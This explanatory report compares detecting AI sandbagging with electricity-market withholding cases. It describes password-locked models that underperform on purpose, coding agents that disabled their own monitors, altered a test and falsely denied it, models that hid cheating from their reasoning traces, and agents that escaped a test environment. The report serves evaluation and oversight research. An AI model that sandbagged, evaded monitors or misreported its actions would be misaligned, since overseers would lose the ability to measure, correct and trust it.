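Being able to train the models helped the team catch Cedar and clear Maple, but it also led the team to drop its suspicion of Oak. The team had no time to train Oak on a hacking example, so it used examples from other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and took this as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one hacking example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points. They think that with enough time the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, for four correct out of five.

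### Why the harmless models looked guilty

Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team thought Yew was a larger model and expected it to do better. The team found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, although Yew was essentially the same model as the one the team trusted. A market monitor would make a similar mistake if it judged a 300 MW plant by a 600 MW nameplate rating.

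Baobab's habits included using double negatives and repeating the answer options. The blue team used AI agents to read the transcripts, and one agent reported strong evidence that Baobab was sandbagging on the science questions. The agent noted that Baobab's accuracy was 49.9%, so close to 50% that the model might have been aiming for it. The reference model had scored only 30% on the same questions.

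Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning. Its internal activity also looked more deceptive than it did in a small sample of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more varied sample.

Most of the team's verdicts in the first phase came from trying many prompts and looking for surprising improvements. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses and instructions to do badly, should not have helped an honest model. Yet many of these raised the harmless models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. With so many combinations of prompt, model and task, a few large jumps were likely to occur by chance.

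Three false accusations out of three probably exaggerates the problem. The red team had designed the harmless models to mislead, and the rules rewarded extreme probabilities. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team overstated its probabilities to win. In an earlier practice game, where the harmless models had no such misleading quirks, the blue team accused none of them.

Cedar went undetected in the first phase because it had been trained to imitate a real weaker model. It made the kinds of mistakes that such a model makes, and they were spread over enough tasks that no single low score stood out. One sandbagger in the practice game had instead learned from instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate errors.

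### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

The blue team's best method was to train a copy of the model on one correct answer, written by a stronger model, to a question from the test, and then retest it. This restored full performance in every sandbagging model, including Oak when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game.

Training also improved some harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. The size of a gain was also misleading. Oak's hacking score rose 35 points with training but only 13 with its password, so most of the gain from training was not ability the model had been hiding.

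A grid operator can settle some doubts about a plant's capacity by ordering it to run at full output. If the plant reaches 600 MW, it had that capacity. (In a plant capability test, by contrast, the owner already wants a high result.) Training a model on an example is less conclusive. If the model then succeeds, it may have had the ability all along, or the training may have taught it, just as a mechanic sent along with the operator's order might have repaired the plant.

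This ambiguity matters little for deciding on safeguards. If one example is enough to bring out a hacking skill, anyone who obtained the model and could train it could bring out the skill too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away any possible sandbagging without first trying to prove it exists. Proof still matters for deciding whether to penalise a developer or trust a model with other work.

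The example has to come from the right task. Cedar hid its abilities broadly, and an example from almost any task restored its performance on the others, but this did not work on Oak. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve either one's performance.

Evaluators also need correct answers to train on, which may be hard to find for skills beyond their own. Greenblatt and colleagues tried training locked models on answers from a weaker model that was often wrong, and the locked models often still scored far below what they achieved with the password. They noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills in a similar way, using examples from an earlier Claude.

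Selecting good training examples seems to help. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) took a model that underperformed at programming and trained it on a smaller model's solutions, keeping only the good ones. Its full ability returned within about 100 training steps. On biology questions, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps, though the training examples there were fully correct.

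Evaluators who can't write good answers but can recognise them can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training rewards the successful ones. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, this recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were almost no correct solutions to reward. In the biology case that Jang and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning failed to restore the ability that 10 steps of training on examples brought back.

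### Noise injection

Another method needs no correct examples to train on. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and small random changes to them usually make an honest model slightly worse. In a sandbagging model, the changes might disrupt whatever is holding the score down before they damage the ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues tested this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), using 100 levels of noise and five random patterns to make about 500 noisy copies of each model. They divided the best copy's score by the original model's score to get an improvement ratio.

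The table gives some of their results, and a later one from Taylor and colleagues.

| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | Instruction | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | A note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |
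| Cedar and Oak, average over tasks (Taylor and colleagues) | Password lock | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The Mistral Large result is the most realistic because nobody told the model to do badly. It read a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well, and its accuracy on 30 problems fell to 66.6%. Two of the copies with added noise got all 30 right, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

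Tice and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise sandbagging from the ratio alone. It was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training. Its flags would be less reliable in use, where sandbagging is presumably rarer than in the experiment. If one model in 50 sandbagged and the classifier were equally accurate on both kinds of model, it would catch 19 of the 20 sandbaggers among 1,000 models. It would also flag 37 models that were not sandbagging, so about two in three flags would be false.

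The comparison also favours the method because the honest models were the same models doing their best, so many of them started with high scores and had little room to improve. A model that starts at 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11. In practice, an evaluator needs to distinguish a sandbagger from a model that can't do the task, and both start low. A model that guesses randomly on 100 questions with four options each gets about 25 right. If the noise reshuffled its guesses in each of 500 copies, the best copy would get about 38, a ratio of 1.5, without any hidden ability.

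Later tests were less encouraging. The ratios for Cedar and Oak barely differed from those for normal performance. Jang and colleagues found that moderate noise raised the programming scores of models they had trained to underperform, but only for a narrow range of noise levels, beyond which all the scores collapsed. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues reported in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026) that two password-locked models had about 16% accuracy with noise, but above 50% with five worked examples in the prompt. Noise seems better at disrupting an instruction to underperform than a habit trained into the weights, although the two password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested are exceptions.

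### Patterns in the wrong answers

Some signs of sandbagging might show up in the answers themselves. Psychologists test for faked memory loss with a series of two-option questions. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. This method is appealing for AI testing because evaluators know the exact score expected from pure guessing and don't have to predict what the model should score.

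*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would give 10%. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, and two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. When the models were told instead to pick the least likely answer, their scores fell as low as 2.4%. This shows that they could avoid correct answers, although the instruction to underperform did not make them do so.

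Other experiments did produce scores below chance, apparently because their prompts pushed the models towards wrong answers. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.3 means it started below 10% on science questions where guessing usually gives about 25%. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Cacioli's, scored 6.5% on a similar set in tests by Niyigaba and colleagues. So the method can catch a model that aims for wrong answers, but it would probably miss one like Cedar that imitates a weaker model. A model that doesn't know the answers can also score below chance if the questions contain tempting wrong answers, so an evaluator would need to look at which wrong answers it chose.

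Cacioli's third model, Llama 3 8B, did follow the instruction to underperform, but crudely. It favoured the middle of the list, choosing option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. This might have been a quirk of how the questions were written, so he repeated the test on 2,000 questions, with the options first in their original order and then rotated. Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the model chose E about half the time in both versions. In the rotated version, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E, far above its honest average of 38%, and 4.3% when the correct answer was at A.

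Cacioli measured the effect with normalised entropy, which is 1 when a model spreads its answers evenly over all ten positions and 0 when it always picks the same one. Entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when the model was sandbagging. An evaluator can calculate this from the answers alone. But only one model has shown the pattern, and nobody knows how often an honest model under pressure would show it. The pattern was also less regular on individual questions than Cacioli had predicted. The model kept the same letter after rotation only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% he had set in advance as confirmation. A more capable model would probably sandbag in a way that is harder to detect.

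### Looking inside the model

Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded the activity of every head in four models as the models answered 400 questions, once when the model was not sandbagging and once when the prompt encouraged wrong answers. Then they linked the heads whose activity varied together and sorted them into groups.

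Heads had fewer links within their own groups when the models were sandbagging than when they were not, in all 16 comparisons (four models, each with four ways of forming the groups). The drops ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt alone changed the figure by up to 0.24 points, so a single small drop would be weak evidence that a particular model was sandbagging.

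The pattern was more useful for recovering ability. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links raised the sandbagging models' scores more than switching off random heads did, and when the models were trying, it lowered their scores by at most 1.25 points. Niyigaba and colleagues then trained those heads on correct examples. The table shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions, with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, for comparison.

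| Model | Sandbagging | After noise | After LoRA fine-tuning | After adjusting the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

Adjusting the heads gave about 52% on the two password-locked models, well ahead of ordinary fine-tuning. But putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well, at 58% and 51%, without changing the model. Because ordinary prompting can unlock these models, they are not a hard test of a new method.

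**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to recognise a state, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. In the auditing game, probes scored Cedar as unusually deceptive on many tasks and were arguably the best method of the first phase. The blue team didn't trust them enough to act on this, partly because the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The probes never worked on Oak, whose deception scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was given its password. The rules also stopped the red team from training models specifically to fool probes, a restriction a dishonest developer would not face.

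Researchers at FAR.AI have since built stronger probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes are false. They tested the probes on eight models, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. For five of the eight, the probes scored a false denial higher than an honest one more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

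The weakest result, 63%, was for a model trained to sandbag in mathematics. It rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the model's own sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, without the example, the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, in which case its denial was not a lie. If so, a lie detector will miss a model that underperforms out of habit. The same explanation might also apply to the failure on Oak.

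A probe also measures only the model's state during the test. One of the eight models promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the model gave the same denials to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of them. The probe would therefore detect very little in an evaluation that failed to trigger the hidden goal.

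### Planted and natural sandbagging

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately made the models underperform, and a model that developed this behavior on its own might be easier or harder to catch. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to do badly, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that had to work out for itself when to hold back might reveal this in its reasoning, as Mistral Large did. But it might also adapt to attempts to bring out its ability, which a password lock can't do.

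A lock added at the end of training may also be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models that learned simple number tasks. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. They still needed only a small number, but nobody has repeated the comparison on a model close to the size of those that companies release.

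The samples are also small. Training on one example worked on both sandbaggers in the final game, but a method that fails on three-quarters of such models would still work on both about 6% of the time. Both sandbaggers had also started as the same Llama model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 sandbagging models, but they come from only three small original models, and its main tests all use multiple-choice science questions.

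Nearly all the tasks have answers that a computer can check, so an evaluator can choose a correct example to train on and see at once whether the score has recovered. Open-ended work, such as planning a research project, may have no agreed correct answer, and a slightly worse plan could go unnoticed.

Evaluators could estimate their error rates more accurately if they were tested during ordinary work. A regulator could occasionally add two models to those an evaluator is already examining, one with a known hidden ability and an unmodified copy, and reveal afterwards which was which. Over several years, this would show how often the evaluator misses sandbagging and how often it wrongly flags models that aren't sandbagging, under the same deadlines and with the same access as in its real cases.

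## Case files: recordings, emails and reasoning traces

Researchers know that a password-locked model is sandbagging because they trained it to. In a power market, investigators come closest to that certainty when they find recordings or emails in which employees explain to one another what they are doing. Such evidence has settled cases that output figures alone could not. For AI, the nearest equivalents are developers' internal records and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

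### Two days at Reliant

In 2000, Reliant had 15 generating units in California with about 3,800 MW of capacity, less than 7% of the state's total. It also held a forward position that would gain value if prices for later delivery rose. On June 19, forward prices fell unexpectedly and the position lost money. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2003), Reliant's vice president of power trading told the traders to respond.

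The next day, the traders cut their offer in California's day-ahead auction by about 1,000 MW to see whether the price would rise and raise forward prices too. They offered only slightly more the day after. Meanwhile, Reliant took units it would normally have offered and did maintenance on them that could have waited.

On weekdays in the previous two weeks, Reliant had offered an average of about 1,130 MW and never less than 950 MW. For June 21 and 22 it sold an average of about 130 MW, and in 25 of the 48 hours it sold nothing. These figures alone would have looked suspicious, but it took recordings of the traders' phone calls to rule out an innocent cause, such as maintenance on several units. The traders mentioned "market manipulation attempts on our part" and recalled that everybody had found it "really exciting that we were gonna play some market power".

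Reliant's traders were trying to rescue a position outside the day-ahead market, so an analyst who calculated only the company's profit in that market would have missed the motive. California's grid operator declared no emergency on either day, and an analyst reviewing only emergencies would have overlooked both dates.

FERC learned about the calls more than two years later. It opened a broad investigation in February 2002, and its staff ordered Reliant to review its market data and the transcripts of its traders' calls. Late that year, Reliant reported what it had found.

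### How FERC's staff calculated the payment

Reliant agreed to pay $13,817,274 to the auction's customers. FERC's staff calculated this figure by estimating what the price would have been if Reliant had behaved as usual. For each hour, they took the average amount Reliant had offered at that time of day over the previous two weeks and subtracted what it actually sold. They added the missing megawatts to the auction at a price of zero and worked out the new clearing price. Each buyer received the difference between the actual price and this estimate, multiplied by the amount it had bought.

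Suppose the missing amount in one hour was 1,000 MW, and adding it lowered the price from $150 to $144 (both invented). A utility that had bought 5,000 MW would receive $30,000 for that hour.

Ontario's impact test is similar, but it normally adds the missing capacity at the plant's reference price. FERC's staff used zero because power offered at zero always sells, so it lowers the price as much as that quantity can. This made the payment an upper limit on what day-ahead buyers had lost. The payment did not include a penalty or any gain Reliant may have made on its forward position.

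Reliant neither admitted nor denied breaking any rule, but it accepted two further conditions. It had to offer all available capacity from its California plants until at least the end of 2006, even if the general must-offer rule ended sooner. For two years, it also had to pay an independent engineering company to audit its outages every six months. The engineers would check whether each outage was legitimate and whether it lasted longer than necessary, then send their findings directly to FERC without letting Reliant review them first.

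FERC commissioner William Massey voted for the agreement with reservations. He would also have temporarily limited Reliant's right to sell at market prices, as a deterrent. But he was unsure that FERC could have won the $13.8 million in court, and the agreement let it publish the recordings immediately.

A second FERC *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2003), issued in October, settled other claims against Reliant for $25 million, plus up to $25 million more from auctioning the use of some of its plants. Reliant had to keep recordings of its traders' calls for three years and have compliance staff listen to some of them at random. After reading the company's operations logs and transcripts of its dispatchers' calls, FERC also ended its investigation into whether Reliant had physically withheld power at other times between May 2000 and June 2001. The traders' recordings account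 for only two days of the output gap that Joskow and Kahn found at Reliant in June 2000, and nobody has established how much of the rest was deliberate.

### Real faults at TransAlta

Reliant had chosen to do maintenance, whereas TransAlta, a power company in Alberta, Canada, had real breakdowns. Investigators therefore had to judge the timing of TransAlta's repairs, as with the leaking boiler tube in California.

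TransAlta ran several coal-fired units whose output belonged to other companies under long-term contracts. When one of these units was out of service, the buyer lost the electricity, and TransAlta paid the buyer compensation based on recent average prices. But TransAlta had other power to sell, which earned more when prices rose. The main cost of withholding is normally the lost margin on the idle unit, and here most of that fell on the buyer. TransAlta therefore profited if its extra earnings exceeded the compensation.

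The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Market Surveillance Administrator allegations against TransAlta Corporation et al* (2015) quotes a plan TransAlta staff drew up in October 2010. If other plants in the province were out and a unit developed a leak, the company would shut the unit down immediately instead of waiting for the weekend. Senior managers had approved the strategy by November 18, and TransAlta used it the next day.

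The table shows the four events, with amounts in Canadian dollars. The gains are TransAlta's own estimates and cover its whole bidding strategy on those days. The prices are averages per megawatt-hour, estimated by an economist for the Market Surveillance Administrator, Alberta's market monitor. Ranges reflect different assumptions about when TransAlta would otherwise have made the repairs.

| Start of outage | Units | TransAlta's estimated gain | Actual price | Price with later repairs |
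|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2010 | Sundance 5 | $247,862 | $147 | $126 |
| November 23, 2010 | Sundance 2 | $457,500 | $192 | $160 |
| December 13, 2010 | Sundance 2 and 6, Keephills 1 | $4,619,902 | $109–111 | $82–100 |
| February 16, 2011 | Keephills 2 | $1,712,404 | $333–569 | $212–649 |

TransAlta's experts calculated smaller effects but agreed that the timing had raised prices. In one of the two February scenarios, waiting would have made prices higher, because the unit would have been offline on Friday evening instead of Wednesday evening.

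On November 19, a valve that controlled the water level at Sundance 5 began to fail. Staff switched to manual control, and the unit ran steadily at 280 MW. TransAlta told the buyer it would shut the unit down at 9 p.m. for repairs over the weekend. But an employee who decided how to offer the company's plants to the market had calculated that an earlier shutdown would be profitable, and the unit was off by 6 p.m. He reported the next day that going off early had cost about $5,000.

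Four days later, TransAlta cut the output of Sundance 2 during the day to repair another valve. The same employee wrote to colleagues: "We determined to take the derate during the day for a price impact." At the hearing, the plant's operations manager testified that scalding water had been spraying from the valve and endangering staff. The plant's log books did not mention this, although the law required staff to record anything that might affect the plant's safety. In written statements, the manager and a colleague at another unit explained in nearly identical sentences that log books "can contain limited information at times". The commission inferred from the missing entry that there had been no serious danger.

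In December, the company that owned the output of Keephills 1 asked TransAlta to delay its shutdown until 7 p.m. TransAlta refused, telling the buyer that the boiler had a big leak that had got worse, but the repair report recorded two small leaks.

### Proving the purpose

TransAlta argued that the monitor had to prove intention. The commission agreed that the rules implied an anticompetitive purpose, but held that the monitor didn't need direct evidence of it. It could infer the purpose by assuming that a company intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. The commission was following Canadian competition law, in which a tribunal had observed that intention is almost impossible to prove against a company without a "smoking gun".

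The commission also treated the breaches as strict liability offences. Once the monitor had shown that they probably took place, TransAlta could escape liability by proving that it had taken all reasonable care or that officials had led it to believe its conduct was legal, but it proved neither.

TransAlta's emails had already supplied conclusive evidence, so the ruling will matter more in a case against a company whose staff write less down. Such a company would still have to act on its plans to make money, and Benatia and Billette de Villemeur (2021), in *Strategic Reneging in Sequential Imperfect Markets*, suggest that its offers to the market could be evidence. They used machine learning to predict how TransAlta would have offered its plants without the outages. TransAlta's actual offers differed from the predictions in ways that would make sense for a company that knew about the outages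 in advance.

In October 2015, TransAlta agreed to pay about $56 million: $26.9 million in profits, a $25 million penalty and $4.3 million for the monitor's costs (Alberta Utilities Commission, *AUC approves $56 million TransAlta market manipulation settlement*, 2015). The settlement also covered one breach involving trading on unpublished outage information. The commission wanted the total to be too high for any company to regard as "a licensing fee for transgressions".

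Benatia and Billette de Villemeur estimate that TransAlta gained nearly $35 million over the winter, while Alberta's electricity costs rose by more than $330 million, or 20%. By these estimates, buyers lost more than nine dollars for each dollar TransAlta gained, because its rivals also sold at the higher prices. The $330 million estimate depends on predictions of how every company would have bid, so it is less certain than it looks. The official investigation put the harm at $100 million, which is still nearly four times the profits TransAlta gave up.

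### Hints and false limits

Employees don't always state a plan so openly. In the spring of 2000, Williams sold almost all the electricity from AES's power plants in southern California. The Sacramento Bee's *Firms exploited energy crisis with nudges and winks* reports that some of these plants had to sell at no more than $63 per megawatt-hour. When those plants were out of service, Williams could sell power from other units for up to $750. In a recorded call, a Williams official told an AES employee that it "wouldn't hurt Williams' feelings if the outage ran long". A more senior AES employee called back to make sure Williams wouldn't penalise AES for the delay. AES then told the grid operator it needed more time for repairs.

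The grid operator calculated that the shutdowns had earned Williams an extra $10.8 million. Williams refunded $8 million without admitting wrongdoing. Nobody in the quoted calls told AES to keep a working plant shut, but the callback shows that AES had understood the hint.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, built a case against EDF from technical data. When the grid operator needs a gas plant on standby, it often pays the plant to run at its lowest stable output. EDF declared a minimum of 250 MW for units at its West Burton B plant that could run at 190 MW, so the operator had to buy 60 MW more than it needed each time. *EDF Energy (Thermal Generation) Limited*, a presentation by an Ofgem official (Macwhinnie, 2021), explains that Ofgem had noticed EDF changing the figure often. EDF declared a higher minimum when the operator might call on the plant than when the plant was already due to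 run, though the plant's physical limits should not depend on who is about to pay for its output. EDF agreed to pay £6 million, and Ofgem avoided the cost of a full investigation.

Ofgem could treat the pattern as evidence against EDF without asking what anyone at the company was thinking. An AI evaluator who varies a model's incentives looks for the same kind of pattern.

### Records inside AI companies

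A developer that arranged a low score would probably leave records like TransAlta's. These might include messages about when to stop testing, drafts of the results, and logs of the computing power its evaluators used. No such records about a dangerous-capability test seem to have become public, but investigations of other incidents show who controls access to a developer's files.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend a total of six days in its offices investigating the agents' behaviour. The researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had removed no information important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI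 had set the terms of the review and limited its scope to roughly the week of the breach.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, including an alert from a monitoring tool on June 27, before the week the outside researchers were allowed to examine.

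FERC also relied on Reliant, the company under investigation, to search its own records. However, FERC chose a period of almost 18 months and ordered Reliant to produce the calls. If Reliant could have picked one week of June 2000 for FERC to examine, it could easily have avoided the two days that mattered.

Alberta's treatment of the missing log entry would also be useful for AI. The commission could draw a conclusion from the missing entry only because the law required staff to keep a log. If developers had to record every elicitation method they tried, with the date and result, a gap in the log would count against them. At present, an evaluator who finds no record of a serious attempt to bring out a model's hacking skill can't tell whether the developer‌ never made one or just didn't record it.

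### How much a reasoning trace reveals

As evidence, a model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, resembles a trader's recorded phone call. If a model writes that it should stay below 50% to avoid retraining and then scores 48%, an evaluator has both the low score and an apparent reason for it. But the trace may leave out the real reason.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews this work and cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models relied on the hint, their traces disclosed this less than 20% of the time. Their traces were still more faithful than those of models not trained to reason.

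According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the written reasoning to do the task. On easier questions a trace can be "performative", with the model continuing to write long after it has settled on an answer. To miss a target score by a small margin across 50 questions, a model may have to plan in writing. But a model that has simply learned to give worse answers about viruses doesn't need to plan, so its trace could show no sign of sandbagging.

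These findings make a clean trace weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that a sandbagging model would reveal it in one trace out of five. The hint studies did not measure sandbagging, so the second figure is only an illustration. After one clean trace, the chance is still about 8%. Twenty clean traces would reduce it to about 0.1% if the traces were independent, but they aren't if the model has learned never to mention sandbagging.

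An evaluator can, however, test whether the reasons in a trace are the real ones. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors presented as decisive in a trace and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If a model writes that it failed a task because it couldn't run code, the evaluator can let it run code and repeat the test. A second low score would cast doubt on the excuse, though the model might also have been wrong about why it failed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers shorten a trace, insert a mistake or reword it to see what happens to the answer. Investigators couldn't do the same with the Reliant traders' calls from June 2000, because they had no way to change what a trader said and see whether the company still cut its offer.

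### Training and the trace

Training can make reasoning traces less reliable. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote its plans in its trace. When the researchers penalised it for this, it stopped mentioning cheating but often continued to cheat. Even if developers don't train on traces directly, they may still change them by accident, because the same model writes both the trace and the answers that training rewards.

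The reasoning of newer models also seems to be less revealing. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra had more control over what it wrote, and in tests that challenged it to evade monitoring, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer that monitoring models' reasoning was a core part of the company's strategy and had "no good substitute now".

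OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The drop could reflect real progress, but if the flags depend partly on what a model writes, a model that writes less about its intentions will also receive fewer of them. The result would be more convincing if the flags depended only on actions, such as which files the model changed.

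### A false denial

OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which coding agents weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. The cases show how far an agent's account of its own actions can be trusted, though neither involved sandbagging. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes both.

In the first case, a researcher told an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything while it searched the messaging service Slack. The agent first decided that this didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, but then changed its mind and ordered a subagent to suppress them. The subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The agent truthfully told the researcher that no messages had been sent, but didn't mention that the lists had been emptied.

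In the second case, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra had to copy part of a software system. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it softened the instruction to keeping monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. The agents then removed the monitor and replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked whether the agent had removed the monitor, it said no.

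The altered code proved the denial false, much as the repair report contradicted what TransAlta had told its customer. The agents' reasoning was more informative than what they told the user, because it showed OpenAI that both had considered whether to keep the monitoring. But it didn't settle their motive, since they had treated routine instructions as permission, which could be an honest mistake or an excuse. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. OpenAI plans to compare the agents' behaviour in paired tests, rerun them from the same point and probe their internal activity.

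### Why the traders talked

Reliant's traders presumably didn't expect a regulator to hear their calls. They also had to explain the plan clearly, because it involved several people and power plants. A model that reasons alone has no colleague to inform, so if it can do the task without writing the plan down, the plan may not appear in its reasoning trace.

Messages between agents are closer to the traders' calls. To get the alerts suppressed, the Sol agent had to tell its subagent to do it. Evaluators should therefore keep these messages as well as the traces, and compare what each agent told the others with what it told the user. Agents could still use hints, as Williams and AES did, or gradually soften an instruction, as the Astra agent did. An investigator who read only the last message in that chain would have missed the original order never to disable the monitor.

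Monitoring can make people more careful about what they say, too. After the October 2003 settlement, Reliant's traders knew that compliance staff might be listening, and some may have moved sensitive conversations elsewhere. But a trader has to decide to do that, whereas a model can learn to leave its reasons out of its reasoning trace through thousands of small training adjustments, without anyone intending it or its developer noticing.

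A trace that describes sandbagging is a good reason to investigate, especially if the scores match the plan. It isn't conclusive, since a model may write about sandbagging because it has read about it or thinks the test is a role-play. Reliant's recordings were convincing partly because the company's offers had fallen by about 1,000 MW just when the traders described cutting them.

Alberta's way of inferring intent works less well for a model. The commission knew what a power company wants and could assume TransAlta understood how an outage would affect prices. An evaluator may not know a model's goals, or whether the model understood the consequences of its score. The strict liability approach transfers better because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a model had hidden a dangerous ability, the developer would be liable unless it could show it had taken all reasonable care,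 for instance by training a copy of the model on the task and keeping the traces.

### What a fine can deter

A fine can deter a company if the expected payment exceeds the expected gain. The table compares the two for the four cases.

| Case | Estimated gain | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant, June 21 and 22, 2000 | Not part of the settlement | US$13.8 million |
| AES/Williams | US$10.8 million | US$8 million |
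| TransAlta | C$27 million to C$35 million | C$56 million |
| EDF | Confidential | £6 million |

Williams would still have profited after its refund, although it later settled wider disputes with California for a much larger sum. If TransAlta gained C$35 million, a payment of C$56 million would deter a similar scheme only if the company expected to get caught more than about 62% of the time. Penalties can still work when regulators also make the rule clear. Macwhinnie reports a marked reduction in suspicious minimum-output figures after Ofgem published its expectations in September 2020, around the time of the EDF case.

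The same calculation should apply to a developer if the fine is large enough. Its managers care about money, can foresee a penalty and can discipline the staff who caused it. A regulator could also adapt Massey's idea of restricting Reliant's right to sell at market prices by taking away a developer's right to run its own dangerous-capability tests. That might worry a large company more than a fine.

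A model has no money to lose. Retraining, perhaps the nearest equivalent to a penalty, changes the model rather than giving it a reason to behave differently. The threat of retraining can even cause sandbagging, as it did in Apollo's arithmetic experiment. If developers penalise sandbagging whenever they detect it in training, a model may learn either to be honest or to avoid detection.

Fines can still affect models indirectly by giving developers a reason to look for sandbagging, but fining developers whenever they find it would discourage them from looking. A developer that searches properly and reports what it finds, as Reliant eventually did, should therefore pay far less than one that hides the evidence or never looks. Ofgem reduces penalties by 10% to 30% for companies that settle. That discount would probably be too small for sandbagging, because a developer that never trains a copy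 of its model on the task may never have anything to report.
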